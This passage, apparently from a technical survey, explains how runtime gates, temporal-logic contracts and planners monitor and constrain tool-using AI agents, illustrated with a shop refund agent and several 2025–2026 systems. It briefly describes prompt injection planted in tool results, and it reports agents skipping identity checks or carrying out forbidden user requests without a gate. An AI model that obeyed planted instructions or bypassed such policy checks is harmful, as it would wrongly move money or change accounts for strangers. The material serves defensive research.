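| The order exists, and the amount is at most the balance | `issue_refund` | It can check the balance and reserve the money in one step |
| The shop has not already paid this claim | `issue_refund` | It can look up the key, whoever sends the call |
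| The customer is verified | `issue_refund`, from the shop's own record | The verification may have expired since the agent ran it |
| The request came from the customer | The program around the model | It has the conversation and can track where data came from |
| The complaint is reasonable | An assessor, before the call | The service can read the recorded answer |

Once `issue_refund` makes the checks itself, it handles every call, and its postcondition has two cases. If all the conditions were true, exactly one refund exists for the claim. If any was false, nothing has changed and the reply identifies the condition that failed, so the agent's mistake doesn't lose the shop money.

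The shop should still explain the conditions to the model, because a refused call takes time and the agent may handle it badly. Good descriptions also prevent errors that no gate catches. When Li stripped the tool descriptions of statements about how up to date each lookup was, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%.

This assumes that the shop can change `issue_refund`. If another company runs the refund service and offers neither a balance check nor idempotency keys, the shop can add a gate only to its own program. That gate would still stop the $60 refund on A-1042 in most cases, but it couldn't rule out a colleague's refund between the check and the call, or a late request that arrives after the retry.

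## Rules over a sequence of tool calls

The precondition for `issue_refund` already depends on the past, because the shop must have verified the customer. Checking this requires a record of verifications. When an agent combines tools from several companies, the trace may be the only place where the earlier calls appear together. Other rules concern what happens after a call, so a gate cannot determine at the time of the call whether they will be met.

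Three rules for the refund agent show the problem:

1. Verify the customer before refunding.
2. Refund an order at most once.
3. Notify the customer after every refund.

Suppose an order has $45 left to refund, and the agent calls `get_order`, refunds $15, refunds another $15 and stops. Each of these calls could also occur with the same arguments in a correct run, but together they break all three rules.

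### The rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977, and in 2013 Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi described a version for traces that end. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply this version to agents. A formula is true or false at each call in the trace:

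| Formula | Read as | True at a call if |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not p | p is false at this call |
| p ∨ q | p or q | at least one of them is true at this call |
| p → q | if p, then q | p is false or q is true at this call |
| X p | next p | there is a next call, and p is true at it |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at this call or a later one |
| G p | always p | p is true at this call and every later one |
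| p U q | p until q | q is true at this call or a later one, and p is true at every call before that |

Let `verify` stand for a successful call to `verify_customer`, `refund` for a call to `issue_refund`, and `notify` for an email to the customer. The three rules, which have to be true at the first call, are:

```
1.  (¬refund U verify) ∨ G ¬refund
2.  G (refund → ¬X F refund)
3.  G (refund → F notify)
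```

Rule 1 requires either that no refund occurs until a verification has occurred, or that no refund occurs at all. The second option is necessary because "until" requires the verification to happen eventually, and a run that only answers a question about delivery times needs none. Rule 2 forbids a refund after an earlier refund. Rule 3 requires an email at some point after every refund, though a single email after two refunds is enough.

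These formulas are cruder than the English rules. They would allow a run that verifies one customer and refunds another, and rule 2 allows only one refund per run, even when the refunds are for different orders. To fix this, the shop needs either a copy of each rule for every order or a language with variables for order numbers. The trace also restarts with each conversation, so rule 2 would miss a refund from last week, which a record inside the refund service would show.

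### The first rule as a state machine

A program can check a formula by converting it into a state machine, also known as an automaton, which remembers only as much of the past as the rule needs. The machine for rule 1 has three states:

```
               verify
  WAITING ---------------> VERIFIED
     |
     |  refund
     v
  BROKEN
```

Any call without an arrow leaves the state unchanged. A run obeys the rule if it ends in WAITING or VERIFIED. Here is the machine on a good run and a bad one:

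| Step | Good run | State | Bad run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order` | WAITING | `get_order` | WAITING |
| 2 | `verify_customer` | VERIFIED | `issue_refund` | BROKEN |
| 3 | `issue_refund` | VERIFIED | `verify_customer` | BROKEN |
| 4 | `send_email` | VERIFIED | `send_email` | BROKEN |

Verifying the customer after the refund doesn't help, because no arrow leaves BROKEN. A gate can compute the next state before running a call and block the call if that state is BROKEN. The machine then stays in WAITING, so the agent can verify the customer and try the refund again.

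### Violations that a gate can and cannot stop

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) defines a rule as enforceable during a run if some beginning of a run breaks it whatever happens afterwards. Rules 1 and 2 meet this definition because once the agent has refunded an unverified customer, or refunded twice, no later call can make the run obey the rule. Researchers call such rules safety properties, regardless of how much harm a violation does.

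The machine for Rule 3 has only two states, one where the agent has no email to send and one where it still has to send one. A refund moves the machine to the second state, and an email moves it back. There is no BROKEN state, because the agent can always send the email next. The agent breaks the rule only if the run ends before it sends the email, and at that point there is no call for a gate to refuse. Researchers call this kind of rule a liveness property.

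A gate still has some options:

- **Remind the agent.** When the agent tries to finish, the gate can tell it that an email is still due. The agent may ignore this.
- **Set a deadline.** The shop can change the rule to G (refund → X notify), which requires the email to be the very next call. The gate can then refuse every other call until the agent sends it. But the agent may simply stop, and if the email service is down, the agent can't do anything else either.
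- **Check a plan.** The gate can require a plan before the run starts and reject one that could end without the email.

For something as simple as a notification, the shop would do better to have its own program, rather than the agent, send an email whenever a refund goes through.

### ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which uses the same rules to block calls during a run and to score recorded runs. Xiao and Liu list the company Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and the code grew out of the company's open-source software, so they probably have a commercial interest in the results.

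ContrAgent's rules use a fixed list of simple tests, such as whether the agent is calling a given tool, whether an argument is below a limit, how many times the agent has called a tool, and whether a result contains some text. Ordinary code evaluates each test, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

Each contract separates what the agent must do (the guarantee) from what it may rely on (the assumption). For example, the guarantee could be rules 1 and 3, and the assumption could be that the verification service never reports an outage. This continues Meyer's idea of using contracts to decide who is at fault. ContrAgent converts the assumption and the guarantee into separate automata, although in practice it builds only the states that a run reaches. It then gives one of three verdicts:

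| What has happened | Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent verified the customer and refunded her, but hasn't emailed yet | ACTIVE | Nothing has failed for good |
| The agent refunded her without verifying | FAIL | The agent has broken the guarantee for good |
| The verification service reported an outage | IDLE | The assumption has failed for good, so the agent is not at fault |

While the verdict is ACTIVE, the agent may still have required steps left to do. If the run in the first row ends without an email, the verdict becomes FAIL.

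When a call would break a guarantee, ContrAgent can block it, replace it with a safer one or ask a person. It also tells the agent which rule was involved and, where possible, what to do next. It can withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but this doesn't undo whatever the tool did.

Only one of the four benchmarks tested ContrAgent on live agents. SOPBench gives agents customer-service tasks with explicit procedures, some of which forbid what the user wants. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

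| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

On tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's agent completed all of them. With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt stopped 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. However, SOPBench supplies its procedures in a structured form, and few businesses have theirs written that way.

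Xiao and colleagues measured false blocks by replaying recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. ContrAgent would have wrongly blocked less than 1% of the correct runs for 19 of the models, and the highest rate for any model was 4.5%. It missed about a quarter of the runs that broke the procedure, which the researchers attribute to missing rules. It caught only 55% of such runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test.

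The other three benchmarks also used recorded runs:

- **AgentDojo** plants an attacker's instructions in tool results. On GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 72.6%. A filter that removes unneeded tools did better, with 6.8% of attacks succeeding and the same 71.8% of tasks completed. ContrAgent also took the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference answers, which a real gate wouldn't have. A version that learned its rules from the attacks let only 0.8% through, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks.
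- **R-Judge** asks whether an agent's recorded behavior was unsafe. ContrAgent's F1 score was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, which uses a model as judge, did better still.
- **τ²-bench** simulates customer service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25% to 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but none of them on all four attempts without breaking a rule.

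The last result comes almost entirely from one rule, which forbids sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude's reliable and compliant share rises from zero to between 19% and 59%. A compliance score can therefore be very low because of a single rule about format, and it doesn't measure whether customers were harmed.

ContrAgent's checks took a median of 0.1 to 0.6 milliseconds per call on the three customer-service and attack benchmarks, while AgentDojo's classifier takes about 50 milliseconds and its tool filter about 500.

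### Agent-C: checking while the model writes the call

ContrAgent waits for a complete call and then accepts or rejects it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, moved the check into the generation of the call. Their system, Agent-C, works like this:

1. The model generates a tool name and its arguments, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument.
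2. Agent-C looks up any stored data that the rules mention, such as who owns an order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, whether any continuation of the run could obey all the rules.
4. If the solver finds one, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

Agent-C's rule language has variables, so a rule can connect one call to another. For example, a rule can let the agent read an order only if it has already looked up a user by email, the lookup succeeded, and that user owns the order. A version of rule 1 that used only names couldn't express these conditions.

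Checking all the rules together can also keep the agent from reaching a state where it must break one of them. Suppose the customer has opted out of email, so a further rule forbids any email during this run. After a refund, the agent would have to break either this rule or the notification rule. Agent-C's solver would find no acceptable continuation, so it would reject the refund before any money moved. ContrAgent checks each contract separately while the agent runs, so it would allow the refund, since neither contract would have been broken yet. It also checks for conflicts between contracts in advance, but it would not flag these two, because a run without refunds can satisfy both.

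Agent-C can't force the agent to send an email either. If the agent tries to finish before making a required call, the run ends with an error marker. A rule about a later call also can't refer to that call's result, so an attempt to send an email would satisfy the notification rule even if the email failed.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The table shows how often the agent obeyed the policy on ordinary tasks, and how often it also completed the task. The agent obeyed the policy in every run with Agent-C.

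| Model and tasks | Obeyed, no gate | Obeyed and completed, no gate | Obeyed and completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

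The gains are large for the small model and modest for the stronger ones. AgentSpec, an earlier monitor with simpler rules, did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B on airline tasks (38.7%), although its agent obeyed the policy in only 79% of runs. Agent-C made the most difference when users tried to get something forbidden. No model carried out the harmful request when Agent-C was used, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 29% of the 17 retail tests without it.

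Agent-C is slower than a simple monitor. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a gate. The efficient version discards only the faulty part of the output, which requires access to the model's internal probabilities. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't expose enough of these, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the start. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, prompting again produced 67% more output than the efficient version and reduced the success rate from 42.1% to 36.5%.

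### AgentLTL: one set of rules for scoring, blocking and training

Elkoussy and Perez use a single rule language for three purposes. AgentLTL scores a finished run by the weighted share of rules it satisfies. It can also block calls that break an enforceable rule, while rules like the notification rule are checked only in the final score. The score can serve as a reward when training a model.

The researchers tested seven models on artificial tasks with arithmetic tools, such as fetching a list of numbers, processing each one and adding up the results. A program worked through each task and turned its own sequence of calls into rules about order, number of calls and arguments. There were two kinds of gate. "Block-and-warn" refuses a bad call but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. These are the averages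 over the seven models:

| Setting | Compliance score (0 to 1) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.76 | 65% |
| Block-and-warn | 0.85 | 67% |
| Soft-block | 0.75 | 52% |

Correct answers rose slightly overall under block-and-warn, but the effect varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B went from 51% to 91% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 56% to 79%, while the other five models gave fewer correct answers. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 94% to 71% even though its compliance improved.

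Training worked better. Elkoussy and Perez trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 300 simplified tasks. On the full benchmark, its correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its calls per task fell from 50 to 9. These gains can't be attributed to the rules alone, because the compliance score made up only half of the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to the reference run. Training also makes violations less likely but doesn't prevent them, so a shop would still need a gate for refunds.

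### Soteria: checking a plan first

A gate that sees one call at a time may let an agent walk into a situation with no permitted way forward. Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, introduced, tries to avoid this by checking a whole plan before the first call:

1. The model writes a plan as a small program with branches, for example "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise, refuse".
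2. A verifier checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.
3. If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes everything, Soteria uses the best one.
4. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide, while a monitor checks each call and blocks violations.
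5. At the end, the monitor checks whether anything is still due.

In the shop, the verifier would reject a plan if any path refunds the customer and ends without an email, and it could do so before any money moved. The agent can still depart from the plan unless the shop turns on a strict mode that permits only the planned calls.

He and colleagues used the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve long procedures with files and other software. No run with Soteria broke a rule. The results for the weakest and strongest of the four models, judging by task success, were roughly typical:

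| Tasks | Model | Completed, no gate | Completed without a violation, no gate | Completed, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

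Much of the improvement on retail tasks has little to do with obeying rules. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. The plan included an instruction to make the exchange. The models also ran at low reasoning effort, which may have left more room for a plan to help.

The main results come from one attempt per task. In five repeated runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is weak evidence that Soteria completes more tasks than a monitor alone.

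Most of the compliance also came from the monitor. With verified plans but no monitor, 20% of GPT-5.4-mini's airline tasks and 42% of Gemini 3 Flash's still contained a violation. Planning raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, planning reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

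### Who wrote the rules, and what each system needs

| System | Who wrote the rules | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | A model drafted them and people inspected them | A hook that sees every call and result |
| Agent-C | The researchers, from policy documents (a model wrote them in one test) | Functions for looking up the tools' data, which nobody else may change during the check |
| AgentLTL | A program, from a reference run of each task | A hook before each call, and a model open to training if the score is to be a reward |
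| Soteria | A model drafted them and the researchers corrected them | An accurate contract for each tool, and a model that can write plans without loops |

The perfect compliance of Agent-C and Soteria is less impressive than it sounds, because a working gate always scores 100% on the rules it enforces, whether or not those rules capture the policy. For each benchmark, He and colleagues spent a few hours on the rules, then fixed wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A shop would have to discover such mistakes from real refunds.

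### Obeying the rules and finishing the task

On SOPBench, the model judge stopped 98% of forbidden tasks but let the agent complete only 24% of permitted ones. ContrAgent stopped just as many forbidden tasks and barely reduced the completion of permitted ones. In that test, false blocks caused the loss of permitted tasks, rather than strict enforcement itself.

The benchmarks also differ in how they treat a task that the agent completes while breaking a rule. Agent-C's success measure doesn't count such a task as a success. This makes sense if the agent refunded a stranger, but many of the Toolathlon rules are just good habits, such as listing the files in a folder before writing a new one. Without a gate, Opus completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks, most of them with a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation. Soteria is better by the researchers' measure, but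 a user who needs a report might prefer an agent that writes it without listing the folder first.

AgentLTL gives the clearest example of the harm a bad rule can do. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of answers right, although it followed the reference order of calls only 15% of the time. Enforcing that order made it worse at the task. The rules allowed only one of the correct procedures, much as misuse detectors flagged `isEmpty()` because most programs call `hasNext()`. A shop would make the same mistake if it required `get_order` before `verify_customer` just because the calls happened to come in that order in its test runs.

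After a violation, block-and-warn let the agent try something else, while soft-block ended runs that might have recovered. If the shop's gate ended a run just after a refund because of an unrelated violation, the customer would never get her email, and the gate would have caused a violation of the notification rule. Before ending a run, a gate should let the agent complete any actions the rules still require, or pass the job to a person.

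## Contracts learned for agent tools

People had to write or correct the rules for nearly all of the gates described so far. An agent may have hundreds of tools, and their owners can change them at any time, so several research groups have tried to learn the rules automatically. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) learns contracts for single tools. Each contract lists what a tool requires and what it produces, with a risk label and an optional cost. The program around the model uses the contracts to decide which tools to show the agent at each step, rather than to block calls.

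### Preconditions in planning

This kind of contract comes from automated planning, a branch of AI. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described STRIPS, a planning program in which every action has preconditions and effects. For example, a robot can push a box only if it is next to the box, and afterwards the box is somewhere else. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, with each action's preconditions true when it runs. Hoare's triples can be chained in the same way to check a given sequence, but a planner has to find the sequence first.

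The filter that uses these contracts comes from earlier work by Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*. It treats the state as a set of names for the information the agent has. A tool with requirements R can run in state s if s contains everything in R, and its effects E are then added:

s′ = s ∪ E

Suppose a user asks the agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The agent starts with `date`, `event_description` and `new_time`, and the goal is `event_updated`. The filter tries each tool alone, then every sequence of two, until one reaches the goal. The shortest sequence that works is `search_events`, which produces an `event_id`, followed by `update_event`, which needs one. The filter first shows the agent only `search_events`, then only `update_event` once the agent has the `event_id`. The tools for creating and deleting events stay hidden throughout.

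This state is much simpler than the one in a Hoare triple. It records that the agent has an amount, but the filter doesn't check the value, so a contract can't compare $60 with the $15 left on order A-1042. Effects can only add facts to the state, whereas a STRIPS action can also delete them. After a refund, the filter can't record that the balance is gone.

### From evidence to a contract

Contract2Tool builds each contract in four steps:

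1. It collects the evidence about a tool, which may include the name, description, schema, documentation and traces. Each trace records the state before and after a call.
2. A language model drafts a contract in a fixed format.
3. Ordinary code translates the draft into a fixed vocabulary. For example, it changes "event identifier" to `event_id`. It also removes duplicates and rejects names that are not in the vocabulary.
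4. The filter uses the finished contracts in place of hand-written ones.

The third step is needed because the filter matches names exactly. If one tool produces `event_identifier` and the next requires `event_id`, the filter does not link the two tools.

Babu and Iyer tested this on 100 invented tools for which they had written correct contracts. The table shows averages over models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta. Each row adds to the evidence in the row above.

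| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Correct risk labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% |
| Description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% |
| Schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% |

A schema lists the arguments a tool needs, so models can find this kind of precondition mostly by copying them. Effects are harder to find, and the extra evidence made the results slightly worse. Several models concluded that the calendar search produces a list of events, which is what a person would see, but the next tool needs the identifier of one event.

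The researchers then ran the filter on 283 steps for which they knew the right next tool. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 had written from schemas or documentation, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps, no tool in 7.8% and a wrong one in the rest. With contracts based on traces, it showed the right tool in every step.

Finally, four models attempted 102 tasks each. The learned contracts in this test came from documentation and traces combined.

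| Tools shown at each step | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| The five that best match the request's wording | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| Every tool whose requirements are met | 62.0% | 4,648 |
| The next tool, by learned contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |
| The next tool, by correct contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |

The last two rows differ by about four runs out of 408, all with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both sets of contracts had led to the same tool at every step of the previous test, so the difference is probably chance. A short list of tools does not help by itself, since the agents did worse with five well-matched tools than with all 100. The contracts helped because they identified the right tool. But when only one tool is visible, the planner has already chosen it and the model only fills in the arguments.

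### How one missing link halts a task

Suppose 99 of the 100 contracts are perfect, and the only mistake is that the contract for `search_events` lists its effect as `event_list` instead of `event_id`. The average score for effects is still 0.99. But unless another tool produces an `event_id`, the filter finds no route to the goal and shows the agent nothing. Every task that begins by looking up an event stops at its first step, and calendar tasks made up a third of the benchmark. The same mistake in the contract for a tool that no task uses would be harmless, but it would lower the average by the same amount.

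The fault can also be hard to find, because the filter returns the same empty list whichever link is missing.

Even scattered mistakes by the filter add up over a task. The benchmark's tasks averaged about 2.8 steps. If the filter shows the right tool in 84.1% of steps and its mistakes are independent, it shows the right tool at every step in only about 62% of tasks. A developer could limit these failures by showing more tools whenever the filter finds no route, as Babu and Iyer suggest.

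### What would change with real APIs

The benchmark's setup made the perfect result with traces easier to achieve. The simulated tools recorded their states in the same vocabulary as the correct contracts, so subtracting the state before a call from the state after it gives the correct effects directly. The traces also came mainly from correct runs of the benchmark's own tasks. A real calendar service returns dozens of fields, and someone has to decide which of them counts as the `event_id`. A search for a dentist appointment may also find two matches, or none.

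The vocabulary would also be a problem. Babu and Iyer supplied it in advance and point out that a search could reasonably produce a list, an identifier or both. For the refund service, somebody would have to decide whether `verified` describes a customer, an order or a conversation. If it describes only the conversation, an agent could verify one customer and refund another.

The simulated tools returned a prepared answer for each task, apparently regardless of the arguments the model supplied. The test therefore provides little evidence about wrong argument values, which are among the most common errors in real tool calls. It also included few failed calls, though these can reveal preconditions that successful calls don't. For example, only a rejected booking would show that the departure date can't be in the past. Real logs would contain such failures, but they would also contain failures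 caused by expired passwords and network faults, which can be mistaken for broken preconditions.

### Rules that the developer already stated

A more cautious approach is to collect only the rules that a developer has written down. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a Microsoft Research tool that uses a model to extract rules from an agent's system prompt and tool schemas. AgentPex instructs the model to include only what the text states explicitly, and to return an empty list if it finds nothing. For one airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's replies and 36 about the order of its actions. AgentPex then uses further model prompts to score a recorded run against the rules.

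Besides checking stated rules, AgentPex predicts a plan for each task and checks whether the agent followed it. In one run, the agent correctly canceled two duplicate bookings, but AgentPex faulted it for not looking them up again afterwards, a step from the predicted plan.

Sharma and colleagues scored 424 runs of τ²-bench by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Claude got the benchmark's perfect score in 58 runs, but 48 of these (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. The most common was sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which also dominated ContrAgent's results on this benchmark. More seriously, o4-mini seven times changed an account without first making a required identity check. The other two models never did this, although all three had similar success rates.

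AgentPex's scores are only a rough guide to whether a task succeeded. Given a random failed run and a random successful run, the failed one has the lower score for reply rules about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly by design, since AgentPex is meant to find violations that don't affect the outcome.

There is little evidence that its reports are correct. Human reviewers found no false alarms among 13 reported violations, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could still be about 20%. They also checked ten extracted rules against the prompt and found that one had lost a condition. A gate that enforces such a rule can block valid calls. For example, "verify the customer before a refund she requests" could become "verify the customer before a refund", which would stop the kettle recall.

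### Rules mined from agents' own runs

Other researchers look for rules in agents' past runs. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) turns repeated runs of a task into a mostly fixed program. The method treats a call as dependent on an earlier one only if it uses a value that could have come from nowhere else. For instance, a payment call that uses an access token depends on the login that produced the token.

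A simple version of this method recovered 15,775 known dependencies in travel-booking dialogues with 92.8% precision and 94.3% recall (F1 0.94). A method that assumed each call depends on the one just before it had an F1 of 0.71, as did a method based on how often one call follows another. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these two methods saw only the order of the calls. The simple version relied heavily on choosing the most recent call that could have supplied the value. When it chose among the possible calls at random, its F1 fell to 0.42.

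In the refund service, this method could learn that `issue_refund` depends on `get_order` if the agent takes the amount from the order's record. It would not learn that `verify_customer` must come first, because `issue_refund` uses nothing that `verify_customer` returns. The shop could make this dependency visible by having `issue_refund` take a verification number as an argument, as in the design described earlier.

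El Yadouni and Li also withdrew one of their conclusions. In three runs of a payment task, the agent found the recipient in the payment app's friend list twice and in the phone's contacts once, so they first concluded that the program needed both routes. When they executed each route separately, the contacts alone were enough for all three runs. They write that traces record which path an agent took, "not which would have worked". For another task, the system produced no program because the logs didn't show whether the agent was adding songs to a playlist or removing them.

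Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, go further and use an agent's past behavior to determine what it may do. They record the agent during a trial period and build a graph of which tool followed which. After that, the agent may only follow paths in the graph. The method assumes that nothing misleading happens during the trial, and it can discard rare inputs. If the shop didn't recall a product during the trial, the gate would later block refunds for a recall because their path isn't in the graph.

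Two related systems also learn from normal runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small state machines that predict an agent's next step and can stop a run that seems likely to fail. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) learns where the values in tool calls normally come from and passes unclear cases to a model.

### Needed and permitted

The word "precondition" has two meanings in this work. In planning, it is what an action needs in order to work. For Meyer, it is what the caller is obliged to ensure, and an operation may well run when the caller hasn't ensured it. Here is the difference for `issue_refund`, if the service checks nothing except that the order exists:

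| Condition | Kind | What successful calls can show |
|---|---|---|
| The order exists | Needed | Every successful call names a real order |
| The shop has verified the customer | Permitted | At most, that agents usually verify first |
| The amount is at most the balance left | Permitted | At most, that past refunds stayed within it |
| A manager has approved a refund above $200 | Permitted | Nothing, if managers approve refunds by phone |

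Suppose the shop has a log of 500 successful refunds, and the agent called both `get_order` and `verify_customer` before every one. The shop's rules require the call to `verify_customer`, but the call to `get_order` may be only a habit. As with the balance rule and the false $100 limit, a reader can't tell the rule from the possible habit using the log alone.

Now suppose the agent skipped the verification in 40 of the 500 cases, and the refunds still went through. A program that learns what the call needs in order to succeed would correctly infer that it can succeed without verification. If the shop used the resulting contract to decide which calls to allow, the agent could refund a stranger.

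Failed calls would help if the service rejected refunds to unverified customers, because the call would then need verification to succeed and the log would show this. Traces are therefore a reliable source of permission rules only when the tool already enforces them, which is when a gate is least necessary.

Agents' logs are also weaker evidence than programmers' code. Common usage is probably correct when many people have written code independently, but a thousand runs of one model with one prompt are more like one programmer's code copied a thousand times. In the AgentPex study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke a rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same message in 128 of 140 runs. A detector that learned from those runs would treat the violation as normal and might flag o4-mini, which never broke the rule.

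Many of agents' habits are wasteful. El Yadouni and Li examined 56 recurring tasks in a benchmark of simulated apps. In the median task, 51.4% of the agents' calls either looked up documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call. A miner that counts calls could easily record these calls as required steps.

### Where rules about permission come from

One solution is to keep the two kinds of condition separate in the contract. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, add a set of authorizations, α, to the requirements R. The filter shows a risky tool only if the state s contains both:

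R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s

For a refund, R might contain the order number and the amount, and α might contain the fact that the shop has verified the customer. Only trusted sources, such as a verification tool or a confirmation from the user, may add an authorization to the state. When the researchers let planted text add an authorization, the protection collapsed. A person still has to decide what belongs in α. Contract2Tool's contracts have no field like α, and their closest equivalent, the risk label, was wrong about a third of the time.

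A program can also learn contracts from labeled examples. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from expert-written rules and adjusts them to fit runs that people have labeled safe or unsafe. If a rule against deleting files keeps stopping harmless cleanups, for example, AutoSpec can add an exception for temporary files. In the main test, this raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.98 for agents that run code and from 0.49 to 0.93 for household robots. The robot result seems to cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, so it probably includes runs that AutoSpec had learned from. In a separate test on new tasks, the scores were 0.96 for code agents and 0.84 for robots.

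The code results may also be too favorable, because the model that wrote the safe examples was told to avoid anything the security conditions would flag. AutoSpec can only combine conditions that someone has already programmed, and each domain has 16 to 24 of these. If none of them detects a manager's approval, AutoSpec cannot learn the shop's $200 rule, however many labels it is given.

A language model can sometimes supply a rule that nobody wrote down. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to derive rules for customer-service agents, and two of the researchers then judged whether each of the 551 rules was correct. Every rule from the tool definitions was correct, as were 91.2% of those from system prompts and 80.6% of those from the model's general knowledge. Some of the incorrect rules sounded sensible, such as one against delivering to post-office boxes.

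Rules drawn from general knowledge are the least reliable, but they may be the only ones that cover some serious mistakes. For example, Alice asks an airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's card. The call works, and neither the prompt nor the tool definitions require the person asking to own the reservation. Quan and colleagues tested agents built on two models and found 9 such bugs with one model and 10 with the other. All but one in each group broke a rule that no prompt or tool definition stated. AgentPex's extraction would have missed these rules, and a miner that learned from successful calls would have treated Alice's request as a good example.

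Doshi and colleagues derive rules from possible harm instead. They list the people an agent affects, what each of them values, how each could lose it, and which actions would cause the loss. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because its user has a medical appointment, and the email to her colleague reveals what the appointment is for. Every call succeeds, so the problem would not show up in a log of successful calls. In the shop's case, a customer wants her refund and could lose it if a stranger collected it, so the agent must verify her first. The shop can work out this rule before the agent makes any calls, but the list will include only the harms that somebody thought of.

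## How complete the contracts in existing agents are

Every condition in a contract can be right while the contract as a whole still leaves something out, so researchers judge contracts by two standards. A sound contract never objects to correct behavior, and a complete one objects to every kind of incorrect behavior. In Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, the definitions are roughly as follows, where g(x) is the correct result for input x:

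```
Sound:     whenever Pre(x) is true,
           x is a valid input and Post(x, g(x)) is true

Complete:  for every program f that differs from g on some valid input,
           there is an x where Pre(x) is true and Post(x, f(x)) is false
```

Suppose the only postcondition of `issue_refund` is that the refunded total has gone up. Every correct refund satisfies it, but so does the incorrect $60 refund on order A-1042. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that an even weaker contract, with the postcondition "true", would get a perfect score for correctness because every outcome satisfies it.

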